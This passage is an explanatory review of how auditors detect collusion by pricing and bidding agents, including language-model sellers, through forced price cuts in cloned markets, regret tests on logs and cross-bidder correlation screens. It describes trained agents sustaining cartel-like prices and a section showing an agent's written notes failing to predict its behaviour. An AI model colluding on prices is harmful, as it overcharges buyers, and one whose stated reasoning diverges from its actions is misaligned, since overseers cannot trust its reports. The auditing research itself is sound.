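A cartel needs something to stop its members from undercutting each other. Usually, members are deterred by how the others would respond to cheating, but nobody can observe that response while no one cheats. An auditor who can copy a running market can force one agent to cheat in the copy and see how its rival responds.

### Why an effective threat leaves no trace

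The two agents that both charge $1.81 each earn about 33 cents per potential customer in every period. If one cut its price to $1.63, it would earn about 37 cents for as long as its rival stayed at $1.81. In a cartel, the rival would respond with cuts of its own, and the cheater would lose more later than it gained at first. A price war costs the punisher money too, so the threat of one deters cheating only if the rival would really carry it out.

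If the threat of punishment works, neither agent ever cuts its price, and the records show two constant prices. Two agents that just add 81 cents to their costs leave the same records.

Price movements can also mislead. Fish and colleagues interpreted their agents' tendency to follow the rival's previous price as a sign of punishment, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern, about twice as strong, in a myopic placebo. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeated the analysis on other agents and found that their prices barely moved after settling, which may have dominated the result.

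### Cloning the market and forcing a cut

Tran and Yu's test has five steps.

1. Run the market, then save its complete state, including each agent's history and notes.
2. Make a copy that uses the same random seeds, so that both versions would continue identically if nothing changed.
3. In the copy, replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. Tran and Yu use either a 10% cut or the price that would earn the agent most in that period.
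4. Let both versions run for several more periods, with the deviating agent choosing its own prices again.
5. Compare the rival's prices in the two versions, and then the deviator's profits.

Suppose both agents charge $1.81 until the deviator cuts its price to $1.63 in the copy. In the next period, the rival charges $1.81 in the original and $1.63 in the copy. The 18-cent cut lowered the rival's price by 18 cents, so the response is one cent for each cent of the cut. If the rival had stayed at $1.81 in the copy, the response would have been zero. The comparison excludes price changes that would have happened anyway, because a rival that was about to lower its price does so in both versions.

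### What counts as enforcement

Sellers respond to a rival's price cut even when they are not colluding. A seller that maximises its current profit would charge about $1.62 against a rival at $1.81 and about $1.54 against a rival at $1.63. The rival's 18-cent cut therefore lowers the seller's price by about 8 cents, a response of 0.43 times the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it clearly exceeds this baseline and the cut does not raise the profit of the seller that made it. In the trading market the baseline is zero, since a competing trader has no reason to trade more aggressively just because a rival did.

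The table shows how much the deviator gains by cutting its price to $1.63 for one period and then returning to $1.81, if the rival responds for one period. Gains are percentages of a firm's one-period profit at the Nash price, and each later period counts 5% less than the one before.

| Rival's next price | Response per unit of the cut | Deviator's overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0 | +18% |
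| $1.73 (follows as a competitor would) | 0.43 | 0% |
| $1.63 (matches the cut) | 1 | −24% |

Both conditions are necessary. Near the Nash price, a price cut can lose money even if no other agent reacts. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) forced cuts at several points during training. About 41% of them were unprofitable after 10,000 steps, when the agents still priced almost competitively, and 36% after 50,000 steps, when some agents had learned to punish. Profitability alone would therefore suggest more punishment at 10,000 steps than at 50,000.

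A rival's response to a forced price cut does not by itself show that collusion is enforced. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for punishment by checking whether the rival lowers its price within five periods of the cut, but an ordinary competitor would often do that too.

### Q-learners punish in pricing but not in trading

The test builds on an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, who forced one of two trained Q-learners to cut its price for one period. When both had settled at $1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The deviation reduced the deviator's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Forcing the low price for five periods instead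 of one produced a similar pattern.

Tran and Yu's own Q-learners responded in the same way. The rival lowered its price by 1.30 for each unit the deviator cut, and the deviator lost money.

In the Kyle trading market, two Q-learners traded almost as little as a cartel would, but when one traded more, the other did not respond. The deviation gained 23% of one period's Nash profit. Over-pruning, rather than the threat of punishment, had kept their orders small. When there was little noise, the other learner did respond, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

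### What small language models learn from their opponents

Tran and Yu tested the three versions of the small model Qwen3-0.6B described earlier by pairing each with a copy of itself and forcing one of the two to cut its price by 10%. The table shows one training run for each version.

| Opponent in training | Price with its copy | Profit relative to Nash | Response per unit of the cut | Deviator's gain over nine periods | Verdict |
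|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy (self-play) | $1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −8% | habit |
| A rival that copies its last price | $2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +39% | deterred |
| A rival that cheats | $2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −18% | enforced |

The fixed markup from self-play is a habit, and other habits can earn cartel profits. In the trading market, another self-play agent learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its prompt. At one level of noise trading, this earned 1.15 times the Nash profit, about as much as a cartel would make. The agent traded the same way when it was alone in the market, and it never reacted to a deviation.

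A rival that copies the agent's last price discourages undercutting, because a cut wins customers for one period and the rival matches it in the next. The agent learned to keep its price high. But its rival never cut first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut and did not learn to punish one. A copy of the agent could therefore undercut it without retaliation. All three training runs of this kind had the same result.

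The cheating rival normally charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10–25% in about half of the periods. The agent learned to match those cuts because doing so became profitable as soon as the rival went back to its high price. When the agent met its own copy, each matched the other's cuts and cheating was no longer profitable, even though the agent hadn't learned to match in order to deter another seller.

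Tran and Yu also put a deterred agent and a cheater-trained one in the same market, and both still charged $2.00. The deterred agent lost 49% of a period's Nash profit when it cut its price, while the cheater-trained agent gained 40% when it cut its own and its rival did not respond.

### Why only four of nine runs enforced the price

Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating rival with nine random seeds. The copies settled at $2.00 in seven runs, but a 10% price cut lost money in only four of those seven, and the loss was small in two of the four. In the other two of the nine runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

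The three pairs that held the price without enforcing it did match the cut, but the two agents in each pair then took turns charging the lower price. Suppose each agent copies the other's last price, and one cuts from $2.00 to $1.80.

| Period | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Change in the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | $2.00 | +39% |
| 2 | $2.00 | $1.80 | −43% |
| 3 | $1.80 | $2.00 | +39% |
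| 4 | $2.00 | $1.80 | −43% |

With later profits discounted by 5% per period, the deviator is 6% behind after eight periods but 20% ahead after nine. If the pattern continued forever, it would end up 18% behind. Tran and Yu counted nine periods, which favours the deviator. The conclusion about such a pair can therefore depend on how many periods the audit covers, so it makes sense to report several horizons.

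The size of the cut matters too. For the first of the four enforcing pairs, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the rival matched them, while a 20% cut clearly lost money. Both agents charge $2.00, which is above the monopoly price of $1.93, so a small matched cut moves them towards a more profitable price.

An agent may also punish only in some situations. A price war, meaning a price at least 10 cents below both the Nash price and the rival's cheating price, would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods. It would also have earned the agent about 5% more over a training episode than matching the rival's price did. None of the nine agents learned to do this, because each tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Tabular Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience.

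Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training and rewarded the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. All four agents trained this way learned to start price wars, but three mostly did so only in situations like those in training. One of the three had learned to rely on the period number in its prompt. A 20% cut in period 3 started a war between its copies, but the same cut in period 51 did not. An auditor who waited for prices to settle before testing would have missed the war.

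### Prompted models

Tran and Yu also tested thirteen language models that had not been trained in the market. In trading, none punished deviations unless told to. These traders earned no more than the Nash profit, so they had no cartel to protect. Of the nine models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished. Qwen3-32B answered some price cuts with larger cuts than a competitor would make, but it did much the same when told to care only about the current period, so the response was not a sign of punishment.

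GPT-5.2 matched price cuts, but only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

The $1.81 in the opening example comes from one of those two sessions. Tran and Yu rebuilt that session from the saved prices and notes and forced six more cuts. The rival matched them in full, and the deviator lost 28% of a period's Nash profit on average. They then changed only the goal in the prompt, to maximising profit in the current period. With that goal, the rival cut its price by only 0.40 for each unit the deviator cut, slightly less than the 0.43 expected under competition.

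The deviator still lost 29% under the new goal, because its own later prices changed as well. Its loss therefore can't show whether GPT-5.2 punishes deviations, which has to be judged from the size of the response. The evidence from this session is suggestive but limited, since Tran and Yu chose the session for its prices and forced only four price cuts under the new goal.

### What agents write and what they do

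The rebuilt session is also a good test of whether an agent's written reasoning predicts its behaviour. GPT-5.2's notes contained a rule to match a rival's price cut. It followed the rule when it had the original goal, but not when it read the same notes with the new goal. An auditor who read only the notes would have expected the same behaviour in both cases.

Talk of cooperation can be equally misleading. Tran and Yu let pairs of Qwen3-8B traders send each other one short message per period. Between 79% and 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none threatened to punish a trader for deviating, and no trader responded to a forced deviation.

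Monitoring written reasoning can suggest what to test, but it cannot show how an agent would respond to a deviation.

### Does a response show that cheating is deterred?

Economists disagree about what the Q-learners' response means. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that these agents also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Some pairs settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from them.

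Tran and Yu saw the same reaction to price rises. When one Q-learner raised its price by 10%, its rival cut its own price by 1.26 times the rise. But among the language models that had learned to match cuts, the two pairs tested with price rises matched those in full as well. Forcing a rise as well as a cut therefore helps to distinguish agents that copy prices from agents that react badly to any change.

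Punishing price rises makes little sense for a cartel, but a seller that expects a price war after any price change still has a reason not to cut its price. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing changes in both directions can be part of an equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer a mechanical explanation for the recovery. Once learning stops, each period's prices fully determine the next period's. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, every possible starting combination of prices eventually led back to the pair's usual prices. Prices in those pairs would recover from any disturbance, whether or not either agent was punishing the other. Even pairs with random tables returned to their old prices 70% of the time, though trained pairs did so 99% of the time and took five periods rather than 14. Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies without any collusive equilibrium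 can produce the same fall and recovery.

Calvano and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation. After a small price cut, both agents usually dropped their prices even further before recovering, which seems odd if the market is just returning to its stable prices. But a table of learned prices can take the agents through lower prices on the way back even if those lower prices serve no purpose, so the argument isn't decisive.

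A more serious objection is that the usual test tries only one kind of deviation, in which the deviator goes back to its old strategy after one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that this kind of price cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best possible series of prices against each frozen partner, taking its reactions into account, and found that it raised the deviator's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the gain was still 10.4%. They concluded that prices stay high because the agents never try the deviations that would be profitable.

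Most of these pairs pass if enforcement means that a simple price cut is unprofitable, but most fail if it means that every deviation is unprofitable. A competitor would need to know its rival's whole strategy to calculate the best deviation. Few firms would know this, although they might find a profitable deviation by trial and error. For tabular agents, the auditor can calculate both results and should report them separately.

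The deterrent may also come from the deviator itself. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, shows that algorithms can keep prices high with strategies that ignore the rival completely. After cutting its price, such an agent punishes itself, presumably by keeping its price low for a while. Calvano and colleagues similarly noticed that after a small cut, the deviator often lowered its price again before its rival had reacted. A test that measures only the rival's response would miss this, so the auditor should also record the deviator's later prices.

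### What a forced cut can miss

An agent that punishes only large or repeated price cuts will ignore a small cut that lasts one period. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) keeps the rival's price lower for five periods. After a cut of two price steps, the agent lowered its own price by 0.73 steps, which the paper treats as a sign that it protects high prices. But that is only about 0.37 steps for each step of the rival's cut, and in the standard pricing game a competitive agent would respond at least as strongly. Tests that use longer cuts therefore also need a competitive baseline.

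How agents respond to a forced price cut also depends on what they can observe. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learners that saw their rival's current price learned to punish cuts. In one version of the market, those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update showed no sign of punishing them. A brief cut barely changes an average, so an auditor testing such agents should use a longer one.

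The unreliable seeds of hosted models don't bias the measured response, but they widen the margin of error, so the auditor needs more sessions.

The training results also come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, in markets with two sellers. Even among these models, outcomes varied a lot. When Tran and Yu trained larger Qwen3 models and a Llama model against the same cheating rival, three of nine pairs enforced a high price. Models with more than 4 billion parameters might discover the price war that these agents almost never tried.

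A developer rarely has access to a competitor's agent, so it usually cannot clone the whole market. It can still run its own agent in a simulated market against a scripted competitor, have the script cut its price, and measure how the agent responds. This does not show whether the real competitor's agent would punish a price cut.

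## Testing for collusion from transaction records

An auditor often has a seller's logs but no copy of its agent, and so can't force a price cut to see how rivals respond. The auditor can still use the logs to check whether the seller kept passing up profit that a competing seller would have taken, as a cartel member does whenever it declines to undercut the others. Regret measures how much profit the seller passed up.

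### Two measures of regret

Suppose a seller whose unit cost is c charges pᵗ in round t. Let xᵗ(p) be its sales in that round if it had charged p and its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Its profit at that price would have been uᵗ(p) = (p − c) xᵗ(p). Over T rounds,

external regret = max over q of (1/T) Σ [uᵗ(q) − uᵗ(pᵗ)]

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uᵗ(σ(pᵗ)) − uᵗ(pᵗ)]

Here q is a single price for all rounds, while σ is a list that gives a replacement for each price the seller used. To compute calibrated regret, the auditor groups the rounds by the price charged, finds the best replacement for each group and adds up the gains. The list can assign the same replacement to every price, so calibrated regret is never smaller than external regret.

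The firms in the opening example always charge $1.81, so the two measures are equal for them. Each passed up about 4 cents per potential customer by not charging $1.62. Unlike a forced deviation, regret can't show whether a firm keeps its price high because its rival would punish a cut or only out of habit.

Hartline and colleagues use a two-seller example to show why an audit needs the calibrated version. The sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. One buyer arrives each round and either picks the better deal or buys nothing. The buyer has a separate value for each product, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Instead, seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1, which can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less, charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

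Low-value buyers are a quarter of all buyers, and 40% of them buy at 0.30, so seller 1 earns 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.020 per round from them. The table compares seller 1's pricing with three alternatives.

| Seller 1's prices (low-value buyers / others) | Profit from low-value buyers | Profit from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.66, as charged | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 / 0.52, the best single price | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
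| 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

Seller 1 has no external regret, because no single fixed price would have earned it more. Its good price for low-value buyers makes up for its bad price for everyone else. We compute calibrated regret for each of the two prices separately. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would add 0.013 per round to the seller's earnings, and replacing it with 0.52 would add 0.019.

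### Estimating regret from a log

The approach goes back to *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015), which inferred how much a click was worth to each advertiser in Microsoft's search auctions without assuming that bids were in equilibrium. It calculated the advertiser's external regret for each possible value and treated values with low regret as plausible. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred value. They had almost no regret on some listings but still seemed to be learning on most.

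In an ad auction, the rules and the recorded bids determine what any other bid would have won, but a seller's log shows sales only at the price the seller charged. Hartline and colleagues use the randomness in the agent's own choices to estimate sales at the other prices. The log must record the probability the agent gave to each price in each round, the price it charged and what it sold. They then weight each sale by 1 divided by the probability of the price charged.

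Suppose seller 1 has no special information about buyers and its rival charges 0.66. In each of 1,000 rounds, seller 1 charges 0.60 with probability 0.9 and 0.50 with probability 0.1. It makes 306 sales in 900 rounds at 0.60 and 44 sales in 100 rounds at 0.50. To estimate how many sales each price would have produced if charged in every round, the auditor divides the sales at that price by the probability of charging it. This gives 44 / 0.1 = 440 sales at 0.50, or 0.44 per round, and 306 / 0.9 = 340 sales at 0.60, or 0.34 per round.

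The auditor may know only a range for the seller's cost. If seller 1 had charged 0.50 whenever it charged 0.60, its profit per round would have changed by

0.9 × [(0.50 − c) × 0.44 − (0.60 − c) × 0.34] = 0.9 × (0.016 − 0.1c)

The opposite replacement would have changed it by 0.1 × (0.1c − 0.016).

| Assumed cost | Gain from replacing 0.60 with 0.50 | Gain from replacing 0.50 with 0.60 | Calibrated regret |
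|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0054 | −0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.0126 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |

The auditor uses whichever cost in the allowed range gives the lowest regret. If the range is 0.05 to 0.12, the lowest regret is 0.0036, at a cost of 0.12. If the range includes 0.16, the seller appears to have no regret.

The auditor then adds an error margin to the estimate, which is larger for short logs and for sellers that rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r, where r is the target regret. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every allowed cost will almost certainly fail.

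### How much data the test needs

The number of rounds that guarantees this is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price, m is the smallest probability the agent gave to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% chance of error, the test needs 6.8 billion rounds. Even then, the seller that charged 0.30 and 0.66 could pass, because its regret of 0.019 is below the target. A target of 0.009 would be low enough to catch it but would require about 200 billion rounds. These are worst-case guarantees and a real audit may need far less data, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* acknowledges that the method mainly suits online markets with very many transactions.

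The required experiments also cost the seller money. To give each of ten prices a probability of at least 1%, the seller has to choose at random in one round out of ten. Hartline and colleagues show how to add such experiments to any good algorithm, but their guarantee allows up to 0.10 of extra regret, twice the target in the first calculation. Experimenting in 1% of rounds would cut that limit to 0.01 but require about 100 times as much data.

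### Prices the seller never tried

The original test requires the agent to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops this requirement, since a seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. For untried prices, the refined test makes the assumption least favourable to the seller. Sales should not rise when the price does, so the test assumes that the agent would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the next lower price it tried. If the agent tried no lower price, the test assumes that every buyer would have bought.

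Suppose seller 1 could have charged 0.55 in the example above but never did. The test assumes sales of 0.44, the same as at 0.50. With a cost of 0.10, charging 0.55 appears to earn 0.198 per round but would actually earn about 0.176. Regret calculated this way is called pessimistic regret, and it is the highest regret consistent with the log. No other test that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret can pass more sellers than this one.

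The change helps sellers that skip a few prices but not an agent that always charges $1.81. The test assumes such an agent would lose no customers by charging more, so the agent will usually fail, even if $1.81 is the competitive price. Many of the trained agents in earlier sections behave this way once their learning stops, and an auditor can learn little from their logs alone.

Some firms don't record the probability of their agent choosing each price. The auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often the agent used each price over a period, as long as the agent's behaviour changes slowly.

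### Sellers that look as if their costs were higher

A collusive seller can pass the test by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues accept this weakness because regulators face the same problem when people set the prices.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that this can happen even when the firm gives its algorithm the true cost. Two Q-learners without memory competed in the market described above in 100 runs of a million rounds each. They mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. It was lower at 0.30 because charging 0.60 against a rival at 0.65 is the best response for a seller whose cost is about 0.26. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller,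 but one who considered a cost of 0.30 possible would not.

This comparison leaves out the error margin. The agents chose at random among 19 possible prices in 1% of rounds. If those random choices were spread evenly, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150, while no price exceeds 0.95. The full test includes this margin, so even a perfectly competitive seller would have failed it.

An auditor can narrow the range of possible costs by studying the industry. Regulators could also require pricing software to log the cost that each seller enters, although this wouldn't catch a seller that enters a false one.

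### Does low regret mean competitive prices?

If every seller's calibrated regret falls towards zero, their joint record approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by changing its price, even given what that price implies about the other sellers' prices. In standard pricing games, the prices in such an equilibrium are competitive.

Sellers can have low external regret and still charge well above the Nash price. In the simplest market that Nisan and Zerah analyse, products cost nothing to make, every buyer buys from one of two sellers, and the Nash price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 4 in 25 of every 26 rounds, and both charge 100 in the remaining round. Each earns 3.85 per round on average. If one seller switched to a single fixed price, its best choice would be about 95, but it would earn only 3.63 per round because it would sell almost nothing when its rival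 charged 4. Neither seller therefore has external regret, even though their lower price is twice the Nash price. But both have calibrated regret, because a seller that charged 95 whenever it now charges 100 would nearly double its profit in those rounds.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* constructs a market in which one seller induces another, a mean-based learner, to charge high prices for a lasting share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would by competing, and neither has external regret.

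The sellers charging 4 and 100 also violate Nisan and Zerah's condition for domination-avoiding agents, which drop any price that one other price has beaten in nearly every round. Here, 95 beats 100 in every round. When the rival charges 4, both prices sell almost nothing, but 95 sells slightly more. If both sellers stop charging 100, a price of 3.20 beats 4 in every round, and by the same reasoning prices fall to about 2.

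This condition is weaker than having no calibrated regret, but it may be harder to check from an ordinary log. The auditor must know which of two prices would have earned more in each round, but the probability method gives reliable estimates only for averages over many rounds. Nisan and Zerah prove a long-run result and give no test for a finite log.

Low calibrated regret in one seller does not guarantee competitive prices either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. In their market, buyers choose the cheaper of two identical products. Production is free, so competition would bring the price close to zero, while a monopolist would charge 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and its rival then chooses a strategy. If the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price is at least a fixed fraction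 of the monopoly price. The proven fraction is small, but their numerical results suggest it is at least 0.74 when the rival chooses well.

For example, suppose the rival charges 1 with probability 60% and 0.50 with probability 40%, whatever the learner does. The learner does best by charging just under 1, which wins 60% of the buyers and earns almost 0.60. Undercutting both of the rival's prices would earn less than 0.50. The rival sells only when it charges 0.50, so it earns 0.20 on average. Buyers pay about 0.80 on average.

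The learner has no regret and would pass an audit. The rival would fail, because it could have earned almost 1 by undercutting the learner's recorded price every time. But if it had done so, the learner would have cut its own price in response. Regret calculations hold rivals' prices fixed, so they can count a profitable long-run strategy as a mistake.

Hartline proposes allowing only algorithms with no calibrated regret, which would rule out the rival's strategy. Aaron Roth points out in Quanta Magazine that an algorithm can also have regret because it is "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

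*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives an example of such innocent regret. Its sellers estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. If they experiment less over time, prices settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive one, depending on chance. When one seller varies its prices much more than the others, it has no lasting regret, but the others generally do. Wu and Zeevi compare each seller with a best response to its rivals' actual prices in every round, a stricter standard than calibrated regret. Once prices settle, however, the two standards give the same result, so these sellers would probably fail Hartline and colleagues' test too, even though they are not colluding. They would earn more if they took their rivals' prices into account.

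Failing the test therefore means that a seller has not shown it was competing. Hartline and colleagues think it is fair to put this burden on sellers because algorithms that can pass are readily available. A pass covers only the recorded run, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one will pass whenever the competitive one comes up.

### Screens that use every firm's bids

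In procurement auctions, where the lowest bid wins, the auditor may have every firm's bids. The economists Sylvain Chassang, Juan Ortner and colleagues developed screens for this case. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* explains that these screens use the bids and the auction rule to calculate what a firm would have earned if it had raised or lowered all its bids by the same percentage. Unlike Hartline and colleagues' test, they allow a firm's costs to differ between auctions, but they also require its rivals' bids.

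*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) describes a related screen for missing bids just above the winning one. Suppose a firm keeps winning with a bid of $100,000 and no rival bids below $103,000. The firm could have bid $102,000, still won, and earned $2,000 more each time. If it were really competing, it would probably have discovered this and raised its bid, so a persistent gap suggests that the other firms are deliberately bidding too high to win.

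Chassang and Ortner have also proposed attaching a monitor, which they call a pricing wrapper, to each firm's algorithm to keep its regret low. This would prevent collusion instead of detecting it afterwards.

### Coordination that no single history shows

Some coordination is undetectable from any one agent's bids. In the first-price auction described earlier, two bidders each bid half their value, so each one's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50. The seller receives 1/3 on average if the two bids are independent but only 1/4 if they are always identical, even though each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases.

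A simpler version with only two possible bids shows where the money goes.

| Round | A's bid | B's bid, independent | Seller receives | B's bid, identical | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

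B bids 0.10 twice and 0.40 twice in each case. The seller loses revenue in the second case because A never bids low when B bids high.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when coordination changes only the relationship between bidders' bids, a test that uses only one bidder's bids flags a coordinating bidder exactly as often as an honest one, no matter how much data it has. In simulations with 20,000 rounds, a set of such tests flagged fully coordinated bidders only 2% of the time, while a test that compared pairs of bidders flagged them every time.

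The proof assumes that whatever links the bids changes independently from one round to the next. If that link persisted, it would leave patterns over time in a single bidder's record. The proof also covers only logs of bids that don't show who won. If bids are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, a bid of 0.40 wins 80% of the time and a bid of 0.10 wins 20%. If the bids are always identical, every bid wins half the time, so a record of wins would expose the coordination.

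Partial coordination is harder to detect. Xu and colleagues examine bidders whose bids include random variation not explained by their values or public information. Such bidders have calibrated regret even when they act independently, because this variation costs them money. In one set of calculations, the possible gain from bidding differently was 0.0193 when the random parts were independent and 0.0047 when they were almost perfectly linked. A regret test lenient enough to pass the independent bidders would therefore also pass the coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues checked this pattern numerically but have not proved it in general.

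The researchers also measured the correlation between language models' bids in a first-price auction. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts and removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain. At a low randomness setting, what remained of the bids had an average correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model with different prompts, and essentially none between different models. At higher randomness settings, the correlation between copies was indistinguishable from zero.

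A correlation of 0.053 would reduce a seller's gain from having a second bidder by less than 3%, assuming the unexplained part of the two bids follows a bell curve. The experiment shows that firms using the same model may not bid fully independently, but it doesn't show that this already does much harm.

### Joint tests and innocent correlation

The auditor has to analyse several agents' records together to detect this kind of coordination. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* describes a standard method, in which the auditor predicts each firm's bids from its costs, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated between firms. If two firms keep bidding unexpectedly high in the same auctions, their bids may not be independent.

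Other tests use data on groups of bidders. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, calculated how varied and evenly spread the bids were within possible coalitions in Swiss, Japanese and Italian procurement data. Machine-learning methods using these measures correctly classified 90% of coalitions as collusive or competitive. The data came from cartels between firms, so an auditor would need to test the method again on learned agents.

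A joint test can't treat correlation alone as evidence of collusion. Hartline and colleagues give the example of hotels in a business district, which all raise their prices on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. The prediction errors will be correlated if the auditor's model leaves out the day of the week. In the language-model experiment, the correlation between copies of the same model was 0.110 when the researchers accounted for only two of each order's six features, about twice as high as when they accounted for all six.

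Learning can create correlation between agents' actions even without outside information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a learner has three actions. In the first half of the rounds, the first action earns 0.50 and the second loses 1. In the second half, the first loses 1 and the second earns 1. The third always earns 0. No fixed action makes a profit over the whole period, but a learner with no calibrated regret earns at least 0.25 per round by switching when the payoffs change. If another agent's behaviour causes that change, the two agents' actions become correlated. This is a worst-case example, but it shows that a ban on all correlation would also rule out some algorithms that respond competitively to their market.

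The auditor therefore needs to know how much correlation is normal among honest bidders. Xu and colleagues measured this in an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, where firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. Their data covered 24 days and 77,684 bids from 39 bidding identities. After they accounted for public information and removed pairs known to belong to the same operator, one pair in twenty still had a correlation above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the 0.81 threshold to 0.50, but some of the removed pairs may have been genuine competitors.

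A screen that wrongly flags at most 5% of honest pairs would therefore miss any coordination with a correlation below a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. Xu and colleagues estimate that five coordinating bidders could take about 4.6% of the seller's revenue at the lower threshold. A longer log would not solve the problem. When Xu and colleagues used up to thirty times as much data on the same pairs, the correlation expected from chance alone fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed correlation barely changed. Builders don't use language models to bid, so the auditor would have to measure the normal level of correlation again in a market of learned agents.

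The most suspicious pairs of identities can have a lawful explanation. Five pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but a single operator ran both identities in each pair, which is lawful in this market. The auditor should therefore find out who operates each identity before investigating a correlated pair for collusion.

Xu and colleagues recommend counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to tell lawful operators from conspirators by their bids. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of participants' squared shares, which equals 1 when there is only one participant. The index was 0.066 when they treated 40 bidding identities as separate. It rose to 0.228 when they grouped the identities under 23 operators, which is about what four or five equally large bidders would produce.

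## Automated search for exploiting strategies and for better market rules

The tests so far use price cuts, misreports and order sequences that the auditor chose in advance. An auditor can also have a computer search for the strategy that does best against an agent, which may be one nobody thought to test. The auditor can search in the same way for a market rule under which agents behave better.

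### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

An agent's exploitability is how much more an opponent could earn by playing a best response to it than by playing a reference strategy, such as a copy of the agent. For example, the frozen first-price bidder described earlier values the item at 1 and always bids 0.30. A copy of it earns 0.35 per auction against it. With bids in steps of 0.05, the best response is to bid 0.35, which earns 0.65, so the exploitability is 0.30. If a search found nothing better than a bid of 0.40, the measured gain would be only 0.25. The gain a search finds is therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

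Freezing the agent's policy makes the search practical. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which standard reinforcement learning can tackle. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) applies this to simulated electricity markets. It retrains each agent in turn while the others are frozen and their random exploration is switched off. A large gain for any retrained agent shows that the market had not reached an equilibrium.

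The auditor should also record the frozen agent's loss, which is 0.35 in the example because the seller gains 0.05. Rewarding the opponent for its lead over the agent instead of its own profit changes the search's objective. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses the lead because it makes exploitability easier to calculate, but warns that this reward adds a motive to hurt the rival and so changes the equilibrium.

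### Why a failed search proves little

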